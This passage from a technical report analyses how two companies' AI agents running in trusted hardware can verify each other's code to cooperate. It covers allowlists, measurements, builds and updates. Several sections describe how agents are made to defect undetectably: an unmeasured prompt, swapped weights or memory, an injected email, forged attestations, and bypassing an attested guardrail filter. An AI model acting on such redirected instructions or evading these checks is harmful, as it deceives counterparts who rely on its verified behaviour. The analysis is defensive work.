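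*A* now has to check the launch field as well as the measurement. Company 2 could start the approved program *B* with a different value in the field without changing *B*'s measurement. *B* would then defect against *A*, and if *A* had checked only the measurement, it would cooperate and get −1.

Imamura objects that an agent can't judge the values its operator supplies, because it receives only numbers and can't determine which programs they stand for. That is a serious weakness when the agent is guarding somebody else's secrets from the operator, but it matters less to the delivery companies. Company 1 has no reason to give its own agent a list that would get the company cheated. It has more to fear from the list that company 2 gives to *B*, and *A* can check that list in *B*'s report.

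### Matching the list as well as the code

Zheng and Arden made this check the central rule of Decent, a system for applications whose parts run on machines belonging to people who don't trust one another. Their example is a ride-sharing service with no company in charge, in which separate programs plan trips, set prices and match riders with drivers.

Each machine runs a small program called a Decent Server inside a TEE. The server obtains an attestation of itself, which it can show to anyone. When an operator starts an agent, the agent loads an authorisation list, and the operator can't change that list without starting the agent again. The server then checks the agent's measurement and signs a certificate that states the measurement, the full list and the agent's public key. (The server's own measurement has to be on the list too, since a rigged server could sign false certificates.)

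When two agents meet, they exchange certificates. Once the signatures check out, each agent accepts the other only if two things are true:

- *The other agent's measurement is on its own list.*
- *The other agent's list is identical to its own.*

The second condition is needed because an approved program can pass secrets on to an unapproved one. Suppose company 1's engineers have read *B*'s code and found that it shares forecasts only with agents on its list. Company 2 then starts *B* with a list that includes *C*, a program that publishes everything it receives. *A* sends its forecasts to *B*, which passes them to *C*. *B* has followed its code, so rereading the code wouldn't reveal the leak. *A* can prevent it only by checking which programs are on *B*'s list.

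The same condition protects *A* in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the next table, *A* has the list {*A*, *B*}, and company 2 chooses what to run against it. The first number in each cell is company 1's payoff.

| What company 2 runs | *A* checks only the code | *A* checks the code and the list |
|---|---|---|
| *B* with the list {*A*, *B*} | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| *B* with the list {*B*} | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| An unlisted program that defects | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

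If *A* checks only the code, company 2 does best by running the approved program with a list that leaves *A* out. If *A* checks the list too, the most company 2 can get is 2, by running *B* with the agreed list. Decent requires the agents' lists to match exactly, as a clique-bot requires code to match exactly. The agents can run different programs, but they must have the same policy about whom to accept. Two agents that share a list and are both on it approve each other.

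This strict rule can stop agents from cooperating when they could safely do so. Suppose company 1 adds to *A*'s list a harmless program, *C*, that would cooperate with everyone concerned. *A* and *B* still list each other, but their lists now differ, so both defect and both companies get 0. Company 1 still does better than the −1 it would get if *A* cooperated and *B* didn't. Zheng and Arden describe a similar problem for two applications that want to share a pricing service but use different matching programs. They propose nested lists, in which an application states what list it expects the shared service to have. This would work only for services that keep nothing from one request to the next.

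Decent's users have to trust the hardware maker and the programs on their list. They don't have to trust the owners of the machines, even if most are dishonest. Zheng and Arden checked this with ProVerif, a tool that analyses security protocols automatically. They modelled attackers who control the network, choose the lists for other agents and run their own malicious programs. The tool proved that these attackers could neither read nor forge the data that honest agents exchange. The proofs assume that nobody has broken the hardware or the encryption.

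Agents can also reuse their certificates instead of producing a new attestation for every meeting. In a test with a shared database, Decent handled up to 7.5 times as many requests as a version that attested again for each session. The advantage was large for short sessions and disappeared by about 800 requests per session, so agents that meet briefly stand to gain the most. The comparison used a simulated copy of Intel's attestation service, and the version without Decent attested the machines but did not check which program they were running. The prototype could not withdraw approval from a program once an agent had started, although Zheng and Arden designed a way to do so.

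### A third party that supplies the values

Both companies can instead get their reference values from a third party they trust. *A* and *B* each contain that party's public key, which doesn't depend on either program's measurement, so the companies can build the two agents in any order. The third party then signs a list of approved measurements, and the agents download it.

In Apache Teaclave, auditors whom all the participants trust inspect the source code and the finished programs, then sign and publish the measurements of the programs they approve. AWS describes a "notary" service for a case closer to that of the delivery companies, in which two programs must cooperate to sign a payment. A set number of authorised people, such as three out of five, must approve a new measurement before the notary accepts it. When one signing program receives the other's attestation, it retrieves the approved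 measurements from the notary and checks the attested measurement against them.

This arrangement is the easiest to keep up to date, because the agents' code doesn't change when the list does. It also requires the most trust, since whoever controls the signatures can get any program accepted. With MAGE or Decent, nobody outside the group can add an entry.

The notary is also a program, and the agents need to know that they are talking to the right one. AWS suggests writing the notary's measurement into each agent. This reference is one-way, so it doesn't create a new circle, but the agents need rebuilding whenever the notary's code changes. For a notary that changes often, AWS recommends checking who signed its image instead of checking its measurement. The agents will then accept any notary program signed with the expected key, including a dishonest one if somebody steals the key.

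## What must a measurement cover for a match to be worth anything?

MAGE, Decent and a notary can each give an agent the measurement to expect from its partner. That helps only if the measurement covers everything that decides what the partner does. If company 2 can make its agent defect without changing the agent's measurement, company 1's agent will see a match, cooperate and get −1.

### Undetectable deviations

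Duclaux and colleagues studied program games in which each program receives only some information about the other, such as the name of the company that made it. (Formally, it receives a probability distribution over the programs that the other player might have submitted.) When a player submits the program *p*, the other side observes *o*(*p*). This is different for every program if programs can read each other's full text, and the same for every program if they receive no information. With remote attestation, *o*(*p*) is the measurement.

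A player has undetectable deviations if it can always change its action without changing what the other side observes. More exactly, take any program *p* that the player might submit, any observation *m* that its program might receive, and any action *x*. There must be a program *r* such that:

- *o*(*r*) = *o*(*p*), so the other side can't tell *r* from *p*; and
- *r* plays *x* when it receives *m*.

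The theorem is then:

*If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.*

"Pure" means that the players don't choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To see why, take any pair of programs in which company 2's program cooperates. Company 2 can replace it with one that looks the same but defects. Company 1's program receives the same observation, so it acts as before. If it was cooperating, company 2 now gets 3 instead of 2. If it was defecting, company 2 gets 0 instead of −1. Company 2 gains 1 either way, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium. The same argument applies to company 1.

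Cooperation ends if even one company can deviate undetectably. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in a pure equilibrium, a player who can do this must play its best reply to the other player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is always to defect. The other company would then get −1 by cooperating but can get at least 0 with a program that always defects, so it defects too.

The definition requires a look-alike for every program, but the proof uses only a look-alike of the program the company submits. So two clique-bots can still cooperate if nobody can produce a defector that looks like a clique-bot, even if other programs have look-alikes.

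A defecting program with the same hash as an approved one almost certainly exists. There are infinitely many possible files but only 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 hashes, which means many files share each hash. But nobody can feasibly find such a program, so a company that wanted to defect could much more easily change something the hash doesn't cover.

Testing the other agent doesn't solve the problem because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a program can behave well on the test inputs and differently on all others. Company 2's agent could answer a hundred practice requests from company 1 correctly and still cheat in a real meeting. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't tell them from real meetings.

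Programs don't always need complete information to cooperate. Using the same payoffs as the delivery companies, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight programs knew about one another, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the opponent's exact identity). Each program cooperated if it was at least 80 percent sure that its opponent was one it wanted to cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. When the programs demanded certainty, they needed full information to cooperate. But the players could choose only from those eight programs. A real company can write a new program designed to pass for an honest one, so partial information protects its counterpart much less.

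### What the main measurements include

SGX's measurement, called MRENCLAVE in Intel's *SGX Developer Guide* (2016), covers a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, but their launch measurements may cover only the part that starts first. For TDX and SEV-SNP, the table uses the lists in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*.

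| Measurement | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| SGX MRENCLAVE | Code and initial data of one program, with page layout and permissions | Anything the program receives after it starts |
| TDX MRTD | Virtual firmware, which starts the machine | The operating system and the agent |
| TDX RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Firmware settings; boot loader; kernel and its command line; whatever the user's software records | Anything the software doesn't record |
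| SEV-SNP launch measurement | Virtual firmware and the starting state of each virtual processor | The operating system and the agent |
| Nitro PCR0 to PCR2 | Image file; kernel and start-up code; application | Anything the application loads later |

On Google's machines, two TDX agents could have the same MRTD and share no code beyond the firmware. To tell them apart, a verifier also has to check the runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which change as the machine starts and runs. Software can add an entry to a register but can't remove one, because each new value is a hash of the old value and the new entry. Unless the kernel or its command line ties the machine to a particular application, nothing in the registers identifies the agent until software records it in RTMR3.

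You can't tell what a measurement covers from its name. In Edgeless Systems' product Contrast, the SEV-SNP launch measurement covers the kernel, its initial file system and its command line, according to the company's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*. Two companies that use different platforms should compare what their measurements cover before they compare hashes.

A measurement can also include too much. On Google's SEV-SNP machines, each virtual processor adds to the hash, so renting a machine with more processors changes the measurement of an otherwise identical agent. The values AWS reports for Nitro include PCR4, which identifies the server an agent runs on. Two companies' agents would never match on that value, so a clique-bot has to ignore it.

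The agent also needs to check for debug mode. An operator can read and change the memory of an SGX program in debug mode. The report records this setting in a separate field from MRENCLAVE, so an agent that checked only MRENCLAVE could miss it. AWS avoids this by reporting a measurement of all zeros for an enclave in debug mode.

### What an AI agent loads or calls later

Even a measurement of the whole application may leave out most of what determines an AI agent's behaviour. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) contrasts these agents with ordinary cloud services, whose logic is fixed at compile time. An agent built on a language model plans from the text it reads, so data can change its behaviour as much as new code could.

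Suppose the measurement covers the code of company 2's agent and nothing else. Company 2 could make the agent defect by changing any of these:

- the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. Company 2 could load a model trained to send false figures, or add a small "adapter" that adjusts the original model;
- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model reads before each task;
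- a tool, such as the function that looks up demand forecasts;
- the configuration, such as a setting that names the database to read;
- the memory, which could contain a false record that company 1 cheated last time;
- a remote model, which the agent calls over the network and which somebody else can replace.

TEE_HEE, an agent with its own account on the social network X, had the last of these gaps. Nous Research, an AI company that helped to build it, wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. The developers put the agent's main loop, memory and passwords inside a TDX machine that they couldn't access. The language model ran outside that machine, and they trusted OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, to run it faithfully. The attestation could therefore show that the developers didn't have the account's password, but not which model wrote the posts.

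Developers may also leave things out of the measurement to keep them secret. *Explore alternative TEE designs*, from Flashbots, which builds software for ordering cryptocurrency trades, describes trading strategies that change often and that outsiders aren't allowed to inspect. It concludes that the measurement can't include them.

### Equal hashes, different prompts

Suppose that both delivery companies run this program, and that the measurement covers the program but not the prompt:

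```
prompt = file supplied by the operator
match = does the counterpart's measurement equal mine?
answer = ask the language model, giving it prompt and match
if answer is "cooperate": send true figures
else: send false figures
```

Company 1's prompt tells the model to cooperate if the measurements match. Company 2's prompt tells it never to cooperate.

1. The hardware measures both programs before either loads a prompt, so both have the same measurement.
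2. The agents exchange valid reports, and each finds a match.
3. Company 1's model follows its prompt and cooperates.
4. Company 2's model follows its prompt and defects.

Company 1 gets −1 and company 2 gets 3, although nobody has broken the hardware, forged a signature or changed the code. Choosing a prompt is now the same as choosing an action in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so company 1 also does better with a prompt that defects, and both companies get 0.

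The companies could write the clique-bot's rule in ordinary code instead of leaving the decision to the model, so that a prompt could no longer switch the rule off. But cooperating here means sending *true* figures. If the code reads them from a database that company 2 controls, company 2 can fill the database with false ones, and its agent will send them while following the clique-bot's rule exactly. Intel warns developers never to trust information from outside an enclave, because the software around the enclave controls what goes in.

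Jin and colleagues describe a partial answer, in which the measured code checks the certificate of any outside service it calls, to prove that it has reached the real one. This would help if an independent party, such as a payment processor, held the sales data, but not if company 2 ran the service itself.

### Adding the prompt and weights to the check

The companies can close the gap in the example by including the prompt and weights in what their agents compare. They could build both into the program image, which would make them part of the launch measurement. Or the measured program could hash them as it loads them and add the hashes to its signed report:

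```
load the prompt and weights into protected memory
hash both, and put the hashes in my report
if the counterpart's measurement and both of its hashes equal mine: cooperate
else: defect
```

Company 1 can rely on the extra hashes because it has checked the measurement of the program that produces them. The program must hash the same copy it later uses. Otherwise company 2 could supply an acceptable prompt for hashing and then swap in a different one.

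*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes a check of this kind, which blocks an agent from running if its model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions. It exists only as a simulation and does not produce signed hardware reports, so a distant company would have no reason to trust the results.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a version on real hardware, called Omega. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips, and it trusts no model, adapter or prompt until it has measured it. It works in stages:

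1. The processor measures a small monitor program, and the system then checks and measures each further layer as the machine starts.
2. The user verifies this platform once, including the graphics chip.
3. When an agent first runs, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy, measures each of them and stores the hashes.
4. After each task, Omega measures the input and the result. It returns these hashes with the stored ones and the user's challenge.

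Storing the hashes saves a lot of time. Without Omega, each agent would need its own protected virtual machine, which took about 18 seconds to start, and the model would have to be measured again for every action.

A fuller check makes mismatches more likely because the agents have more ways to differ. One extra space in a prompt changes its hash. A different company name does too, so a prompt that begins "You work for company 1" can't match one that begins "You work for company 2". The companies could avoid this by moving the name to a separate field, as with the job labels for agents that share an image. If one company updates any part that the check covers, the agents also won't match until the other company makes the same update.

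Suppose the agents compare five parts, and each part matches 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. All five then match only about 77 percent of the time. Two honest companies get 2 when everything matches and 0 when anything differs, so they average about 1.55 per meeting. That is still much better than the 0 they would get every time if they left out something either company could use to defect.

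Companies that use a commercial model over the network can't hash its weights. They would need the provider to attest the model, or to run one themselves on protected hardware, which costs more. Even without a model inside the enclave, Jin and colleagues paid about 18 times as much per hour as for a basic unprotected server, mostly because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory.

Memory is even less suited to exact matching, since two agents that have had different meetings will never have the same memory. The inputs to each task also differ, and a single input can redirect an agent. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak data without its user doing anything. Company 2 could email its own agent instructions to send false figures, and every hash would still match.

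The companies have to limit what unmeasured inputs, such as emails, can do. Omega checks every tool call and every message to another agent against a policy, using code that the agent can't alter. If the measured code prevents an email from changing the action, the measurement can safely omit the email.

A full match shows that the two agents are the same, which is enough for a clique-bot because each company knows its own program. For a longer allowlist, someone also has to audit the code behind each hash, because attestation "proves code identity, not benignity" (*The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026).

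### What an attested guardrail establishes

Jin and colleagues built a proof-of-guardrail system that deliberately uses an incomplete measurement. The hardware measures a public safety filter and the wrapper program around it. The developer's agent, including its system prompt, loads afterwards and stays secret, because developers treat their prompts as trade secrets. The wrapper controls everything that goes into or out of the agent.

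A valid report shows that this filter ran before the agent gave this answer, but not which agent gave it. Two developers with completely different agents would report the same measurement. None of the tampering tests changed the agent's prompt, and such a change would have passed by design.

Parts of the test system also ran outside the enclave. It called both GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, and Llama Guard 3, the safety filter's model, over the network. The measured code specified which services to call, but users had to decide for themselves whether to trust those services.

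Jin and colleagues identify two ways round the filter. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass it, so they suggest accepting only prompts, which can't execute anything. And because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can keep testing it until something gets through.

The delivery companies could adapt the design by putting the clique-bot's rule in the wrapper, along with a check that the outgoing figures are true. Their agents would then match even with different secret prompts. But the companies would rely on the check to catch false figures, and automatic checks make many mistakes. Jin and colleagues also tested Loki, an open-source fact-checker that looks up claims on the web. It caught 81 percent of false answers but wrongly rejected 39 percent of true ones. A company's private demand forecasts would be harder to check, since they aren't on the web.

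### Forged matches

So far we have assumed that the signed report is genuine. Now suppose a company can forge one, so that its agent appears to be a clique-bot but runs a program that defects.

Against a real clique-bot, the forger gets 3 instead of the 2 it would have got by running the clique-bot honestly. Against another forger, it gets 0 instead of −1. The forger therefore gains 1 per encounter however many others forge, and matching deters forgery only if forging itself subtracts more than 1 per encounter from its payoff.

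A large one-off cost may not deter a forger. If an attack costs 1,000 and lets the forger cheat in 10,000 meetings, it costs only 0.1 per meeting.

Let *q* be the share of a clique-bot's apparent matches that are forgeries. The clique-bot gets 2 from each real match and −1 from each forgery, so on average it earns

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*.

The company earns 1.7 if one match in ten is a forgery, 0.5 if half are, and nothing if two thirds are. Above two thirds, it would do better to defect against everyone.

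An agent with a genuine report but an unmeasured prompt that tells it to cheat does the same damage as one with a forged report, so it also counts towards *q*. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort, so a company that wants to cheat has no reason to attack the hardware as long as prompts are unmeasured.

Penalties can deter forgery even when the attack itself is cheap. Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025), in *TEEBFT*, assume that anyone with physical access to a TEE can extract its secrets, and they calculate when doing so would still not pay. A simplified version of their reasoning applies to the delivery companies. Say that a forger gains 1 if it gets away with it. With probability *d* somebody catches it, and it then loses that gain and pays a penalty *F*. Forging doesn't pay if

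*dF* > 1 − *d*.

Shamis and colleagues use a 15 percent chance of detection, based on estimates of how often authorities catch price-fixing cartels in a given year. At that rate, the penalty must exceed about 5.7, nearly three times what an honest company earns from a meeting. The true detection rate for forged attestations could be very different.

Their main example has five large cloud providers, at least three of which would have to collude. They estimate that each would lose about $135 billion in market value if caught, and that the threat of this loss could protect roughly $1.2 trillion. A delivery company has far less to lose. If it also runs its agent on its own server, it has both physical access to the hardware and a motive to cheat. Renting the server from a large cloud provider would give control of the hardware to a company that gains nothing from false demand forecasts and has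 much more to lose.

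## Why does a code update end cooperation, and what does that cost?

Two companies can lose the benefits of cooperation even if neither forges a report or hides a prompt. Suppose company 1 corrects a spelling mistake in its clique-bot's error messages and company 2 doesn't. The agents' measurements no longer match, so both agents defect, and each company gets 0 instead of 2.

The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the opening to ef537f25, and the other 56 characters show no resemblance either. The size of the change makes no difference, so two versions of a program that differ by one comma have hashes as different as those of two unrelated programs.

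An agent that receives an unfamiliar measurement therefore can't tell whether its partner has installed a harmless patch or a program written to cheat it. It defects in both cases. Defecting saves it from losing 1 if the program is a cheat, but leaves it 2 worse off if the program is last month's clique-bot with only its spelling corrected.

Comparing the full texts and allowing a few differences wouldn't be safe, because changing one character, such as the 1 in `send_true_figures = 1` to a 0, can turn a cooperator into a defector. The agent would instead have to test what the new program does, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

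### Same source, different hash

Companies that build the same source code can still get different measurements, because the hardware measures the finished program and the build process often adds details unrelated to what the program does. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) lists "timestamps" six times among the common causes, followed by "build paths" and then everything else. The table shows the main causes.

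| What varies | How it changes the measurement |
|---|---|
| Date and time | Build tools write the time of the build into the files |
| Build path | Some tools record the folder that held the source code |
| File order | Tools may combine the same files in a different order |
| Dependencies | A request for the latest version of a library brings in a newer one next month |
| Compiler version | A newer compiler can turn the same source into different machine instructions |
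| Leftovers | Installation logs and caches end up in the finished image |

*It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) gives an example using Docker, a popular tool that packs a program and everything it needs into one image. A three-line recipe chooses a version of Python, installs two libraries and copies in an application. Two builds from this recipe produced images with different hashes, one beginning 44c6fb81 and the other e391a774.

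A reproducible build removes these causes. The developers give the build tools a fixed date instead of the current one, put the files in a fixed order, delete logs and caches, and specify the exact version of every library. After Solarin fixed the date and the versions in the example, two builds gave the same hash.

Some causes of differing builds are hard to notice. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps developers find them, maintains a tool that makes a file system behave unpredictably to expose builds that depend on its behavior. In July 2026 one of the project's contributors recorded that a font editor's output varies with the time zone.

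No build process can remove real differences in its inputs, such as the compiler and libraries. If company 1 moves to a new compiler or library, its agent's measurement will probably change, and then the agents won't match until company 2 makes the same move, even if both agents behave exactly as before.

### How much software builds reproducibly?

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has some of the best figures on reproducible builds. It records the tools and versions used to build each package so that others can repeat the build. Levsen reports that in May 2026 the project could exactly rebuild 95.6 percent of the packages in its current release for ordinary Intel and AMD processors, and 97.2 percent of those in its next release. Debian now blocks most new packages from the next release if they don't build reproducibly.

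Even when each package is very likely to build identically, a whole agent can be unlikely to. If an image contains 50 packages, each with an independent 97.2 percent chance of building identically, the complete image matches only about 24 percent of the time. The companies can avoid this by downloading the same finished packages, but then they have to trust whoever built them.

The figures for Docker are far worse. Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub projects and could build images for 1,123 of them. Only 30 (2.7 percent) gave the same hash twice, although both builds used the same tools on the same kind of machine. Correcting the timestamps fixed another 209. The other 78.7 percent still differed, often because of logs and caches.

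This matters for attested agents because Amazon's standard tool builds enclave images from Docker recipes, and Imamura warns that the results are generally not reproducible. Imamura instead used Nix, a build system that can pin every dependency by its hash. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports that 69 to 91 percent of packages built reproducibly in versions of the Nix collection from 2017 to 2023, apart from a drop in 2020.

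Much of today's AI software is written in Python, and estimates of how often Python packages can be rebuilt identically depend on what researchers try to reproduce. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) studied 12,180 popular releases and two tools that rebuild them automatically. Only 15.4 percent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 percent of the other's were identical to the published packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) reports much higher rates, from 93 to 100 percent across Python's main package collection and three others. However, the full check, which traces a published package back to its source and rebuilds it, finished for only 49 percent of the Python packages. The most common obstacle was finding the exact source version the developer had used.

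The two delivery companies have an easier job than an outside auditor who receives only a finished program and a claim about where it came from, because the companies can agree on the source, tools and settings before they build anything.

Builds also stop being reproducible as they age. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had previously passed a reproducibility check. They could still build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those came out identical, so about 78 percent passed again. Missing dependencies caused three quarters of the failed builds. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes 5,298 Docker builds that all worked in 2023. Less than two years later, only 72 percent still worked, and in half of the rebuilt images at least 22.6 percent of the packages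 had changed version.

A company that joins a group late may be unable to build the program that everyone else is running, even with the right source code. The group can prevent this by keeping copies of the finished image and every dependency.

### The cost of staggered updates

Reproducible builds don't prevent the mismatch that follows a real update, because one company nearly always installs it before the other. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), companies usually install updates gradually, running the old and new versions side by side and sometimes going back to the old one if the new one causes trouble.

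Suppose each delivery company installs an update at a random moment in a window of *w* days. The two installations divide the window into three periods: before either company has updated, between the two updates, and after both. Each period lasts *w*/3 days on average, and the agents are mismatched only during the middle one.

With a 7-day window, the mismatch lasts 2.33 days on average. If there is an update every 30 days, the agents are mismatched about 8 percent of the time. Each company loses 2 at every meeting during those days, so its average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.84. In general, with *T* days between updates, the average loss per meeting is

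2 × (*w*/3) / *T* = 2*w*/(3*T*).

| Window for installing | Time between updates | Share of time mismatched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30 days | 7.8% | 1.84 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1 day | 30 days | 1.1% | 1.98 |
| 1 hour | 30 days | 0.05% | 2.00 |

The companies can avoid nearly all of the loss by agreeing on an hour to switch. Both must have built and tested the new version by then. If the new version is faulty and they return to the old one at random moments in a second window, they incur the loss twice.

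The same reasoning works for *n* companies. Their switches cut the window into *n* + 1 pieces with an average length of *w*/(*n* + 1). All the agents match only in the first piece and the last, so for the remaining

*w*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

days they don't all match. With a 7-day window, this is 4.7 days for five companies and 5.7 days for ten. A job that needs all ten agents to match would be impossible for about 19 percent of a 30-day month.

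Agents that meet only in pairs don't have this problem, because a pair is mismatched for *w*/3 days on average however many other companies there are. A company that switches at the very start or end of the window is mismatched with a partner for half the window on average, or 3.5 days. Switching in the middle halves that to 1.75 days, so no company wants to switch first or last.

If Company 1 tried to avoid the mismatch by having its new version accept the old one too, the old version would still defect, because the list inside its code can't include a measurement that didn't exist when the code was written. Company 2 would then get 3 at every meeting, which gives it a reason to delay the update as long as it can.

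AWS suggests writing approved measurements into an agent's code only if the set is fairly stable. The Consortium and Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* both recommend approving the new version before anyone runs it and keeping the old one approved until the changeover is complete. This is practical only if operators can change the list without rebuilding the agents.

### The security-patch dilemma

Delays do more harm when the update closes a security hole. Suppose a patch prevents thefts that would cost a company an average of *b* per meeting. Installing it changes the agent's measurement, so if only one company installs it, that company gains *b* but loses cooperation worth 2. The table shows payoffs relative to a baseline of 0 for an unpatched agent that receives no cooperation.

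| | Company 2 patches | Company 2 doesn't patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 patches** | 2 + *b*, 2 + *b* | *b*, 0 |
| **Company 1 doesn't patch** | 0, *b* | 2, 2 |

Both companies patching is always an equilibrium, because a company that didn't patch would see its payoff fall from 2 + *b* to 0. If *b* is more than 2, patching is the better choice whatever the other company does. If *b* is less than 2, neither company patching is also an equilibrium, because a company that patched alone would see its payoff fall from 2 to *b*. Both companies would prefer that both patch, but neither can bring that about alone.

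As a result, small patches can go uninstalled and the losses can add up. Suppose a new patch worth 0.3 per meeting comes out each month. After six months, each company loses 1.8 per meeting through the open holes and keeps only 0.2 of the 2 it earns from cooperating. A company that updated alone would get 0, because it would prevent the theft but also end cooperation. So neither company updates, although each could have 2 if they updated together. A company is better off updating alone only after the seventh patch comes out, when the losses reach 2.1.

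Talking helps here, although it couldn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. If company 1 announces that it will patch at noon on Tuesday and company 2 believes it, company 2 does best to patch at noon too. Company 1 has no reason to lie, because a mismatch would hurt it as well.

Company 2 doesn't even have to be sure that company 1 will keep its word. If it thinks that company 1 will patch with probability *q*, it can expect *b* + 2*q* from patching and 2(1 − *q*) from not patching. It should therefore patch if

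*q* > (2 − *b*)/4.

For a patch worth 0.4, a chance of just over 40 percent is enough. The threshold is below 50 percent for any patch worth more than 0.

A company can also patch first and wait for the other to follow. Once company 1 has switched, company 2 gets 0 without the patch and 2 + *b* with it, so it does better by following. If the patch stays useful for *N* meetings and company 2 follows after *d* of them, company 1 gains *b* in all *N* meetings and loses 2 in each of the first *d*. Going first beats leaving both agents unpatched if *Nb* > 2*d*. For example, a patch worth 0.1 per meeting over 300 meetings justifies going first if company 2 follows after fewer than 15.

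Outside rules can also push companies to patch. The Consortium notes that an operator's security requirements may set a deadline, sometimes a tight one, for fixing serious flaws. A penalty for missing the deadline works like an increase in *b*, and a large enough penalty removes the equilibrium in which nobody patches.

Even if both companies install the same patch, their builds may not match. Levsen's figure for matching builds among security updates to Debian's current release is only 82.7 percent, though the sample is small, with 15 source packages failing. If separate builds of a patch match with probability *r* and the patch is worth *b*, the companies can expect 2*r* + *b* after patching, compared with 2 before. If *r* is 0.827, they would be worse off installing a patch worth less than about 0.35. They can avoid that risk by building the patch in advance and comparing hashes before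 either switches.

The dilemma applies only while a match still protects the companies. If the hole lets an operator make the approved program defect without changing its measurement, both companies will defect, as they would with unmeasured prompts, so patching would not end any cooperation.

### How one update spreads to other programs

An update can also force changes on companies that didn't want them. With Imamura's current tools, a one-line change to *B* changes every measurement in the group, and MAGE has the same limitation.

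Imamura describes a way to rebuild fewer programs by putting them in order of dependency. Take a group of four. *A* and *B* check each other, and both also check *R*, a program that supplies road data. An auditing program, *M*, checks *A* and *B*. *R* checks nobody, and nobody checks *M*. The developers build them as follows:

1. They build *R* first, since it doesn't depend on the others, and compute its measurement.
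2. They write that measurement into *A* and *B*. These two refer to each other, so the developers build them together with the method based on Kleene's theorem.
3. They write the measurements of *A* and *B* into *M* and build it last.

| Program that changes | Rebuilt with the current tools | Rebuilt with ordering |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | All four | *M* |
| *A* or *B* | All four | *A*, *B* and *M* |
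| *R* | All four | All four |

A program needs rebuilding only if it refers to the changed program, directly or through other programs. Imamura proved that the ordered method gives a correct result, but the current tools don't use that method yet.

Ordering saves little work for agents that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each has to approve the other and so their references run in both directions. If *A* and *B* approve each other, and *B* and *C* approve each other, a change to *C* forces a change to *B*, which forces a change to *A*. Company 1 then has to rebuild *A* because another company updated *C*, an agent that *A* never interacts with.

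The delays also add up. If four companies are linked in this way and each changes its agent once a month, in a different week, every company has to install four new versions a month. If companies have 7 days to install each version, any two agents that approve each other are mismatched for about 9.3 days in 30, or 31 percent of the time, and their companies average 1.38 per meeting. Combining the four changes into one monthly release would cut the mismatch back to 8 percent, but a company with an urgent patch would then have to wait for the next release or make the other three rebuild early.

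Keeping the lists outside the measured code prevents these rebuilds, but it doesn't always prevent the mismatch. With Decent, the agents can't cooperate again until both companies restart them with the new list. With a notary, they can resume cooperating as soon as its signers approve the new version of *B*.

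## Who decides which versions are approved, and how is a new one let in?

Approving an update restores cooperation only if the old and new versions accept each other. Suppose company 1 has installed an update and company 2 still runs the old version. Each version has an allowlist, and the payoffs depend on whether each list includes the other version.

| Who lists whom | Company 1 (new version) | Company 2 (old version) |
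|---|---|---|
| Neither lists the other | 0 | 0 |
| Only the new version lists the old | −1 | 3 |
| Only the old version lists the new | 3 | −1 |
| Each lists the other | 2 | 2 |

If a version lists another that doesn't list it back, it cooperates with a program that defects against it, and its company loses 1. That company would have been better off if neither version had listed the other. Both companies get 2 only if each version lists the other.

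A list built into the old version can't include its successor, though the new version can list the old one from the start. *Attestable Software Versioning for Stateful Confidential Computing* (Castes and Bugnion) describes a similar gap for databases that run in TEEs, where attestation is bound to a single version of the software and provides no way to move to the next.

The old version could read its list from outside its measured code, so that somebody can add to it later. Or its code could contain a rule about whose approval counts, such as "accept any program signed with this key". Either way, the companies can no longer tell from the code which programs their agents will accept next month. The list controller decides that, and has to make sure on everyone's behalf that each program on the list cooperates with the others.

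### Running two versions at once

Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's guidance, the controller approves the new version before anyone runs it and accepts both the old and new versions while the update spreads. If the update works, the controller removes the old version from the list. If it fails, the companies return to the old version and the controller removes the new one.

The order matters because agents don't all receive a changed list at the same moment. Suppose company 1 starts the new version while company 2's agent still has the shorter list. Company 1's agent finds the old version on its list and cooperates. Company 2's agent doesn't find the new version and defects, so company 1 gets −1. If company 1 waits to start the new version until both agents have the longer list, the temporary difference between the lists does no harm, because nobody is running the version that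 is on only one of them.

For removal, the order is reversed, and everyone should stop running the old version before the controller removes it. Otherwise a company that still runs it could cooperate with a partner that no longer accepts it.

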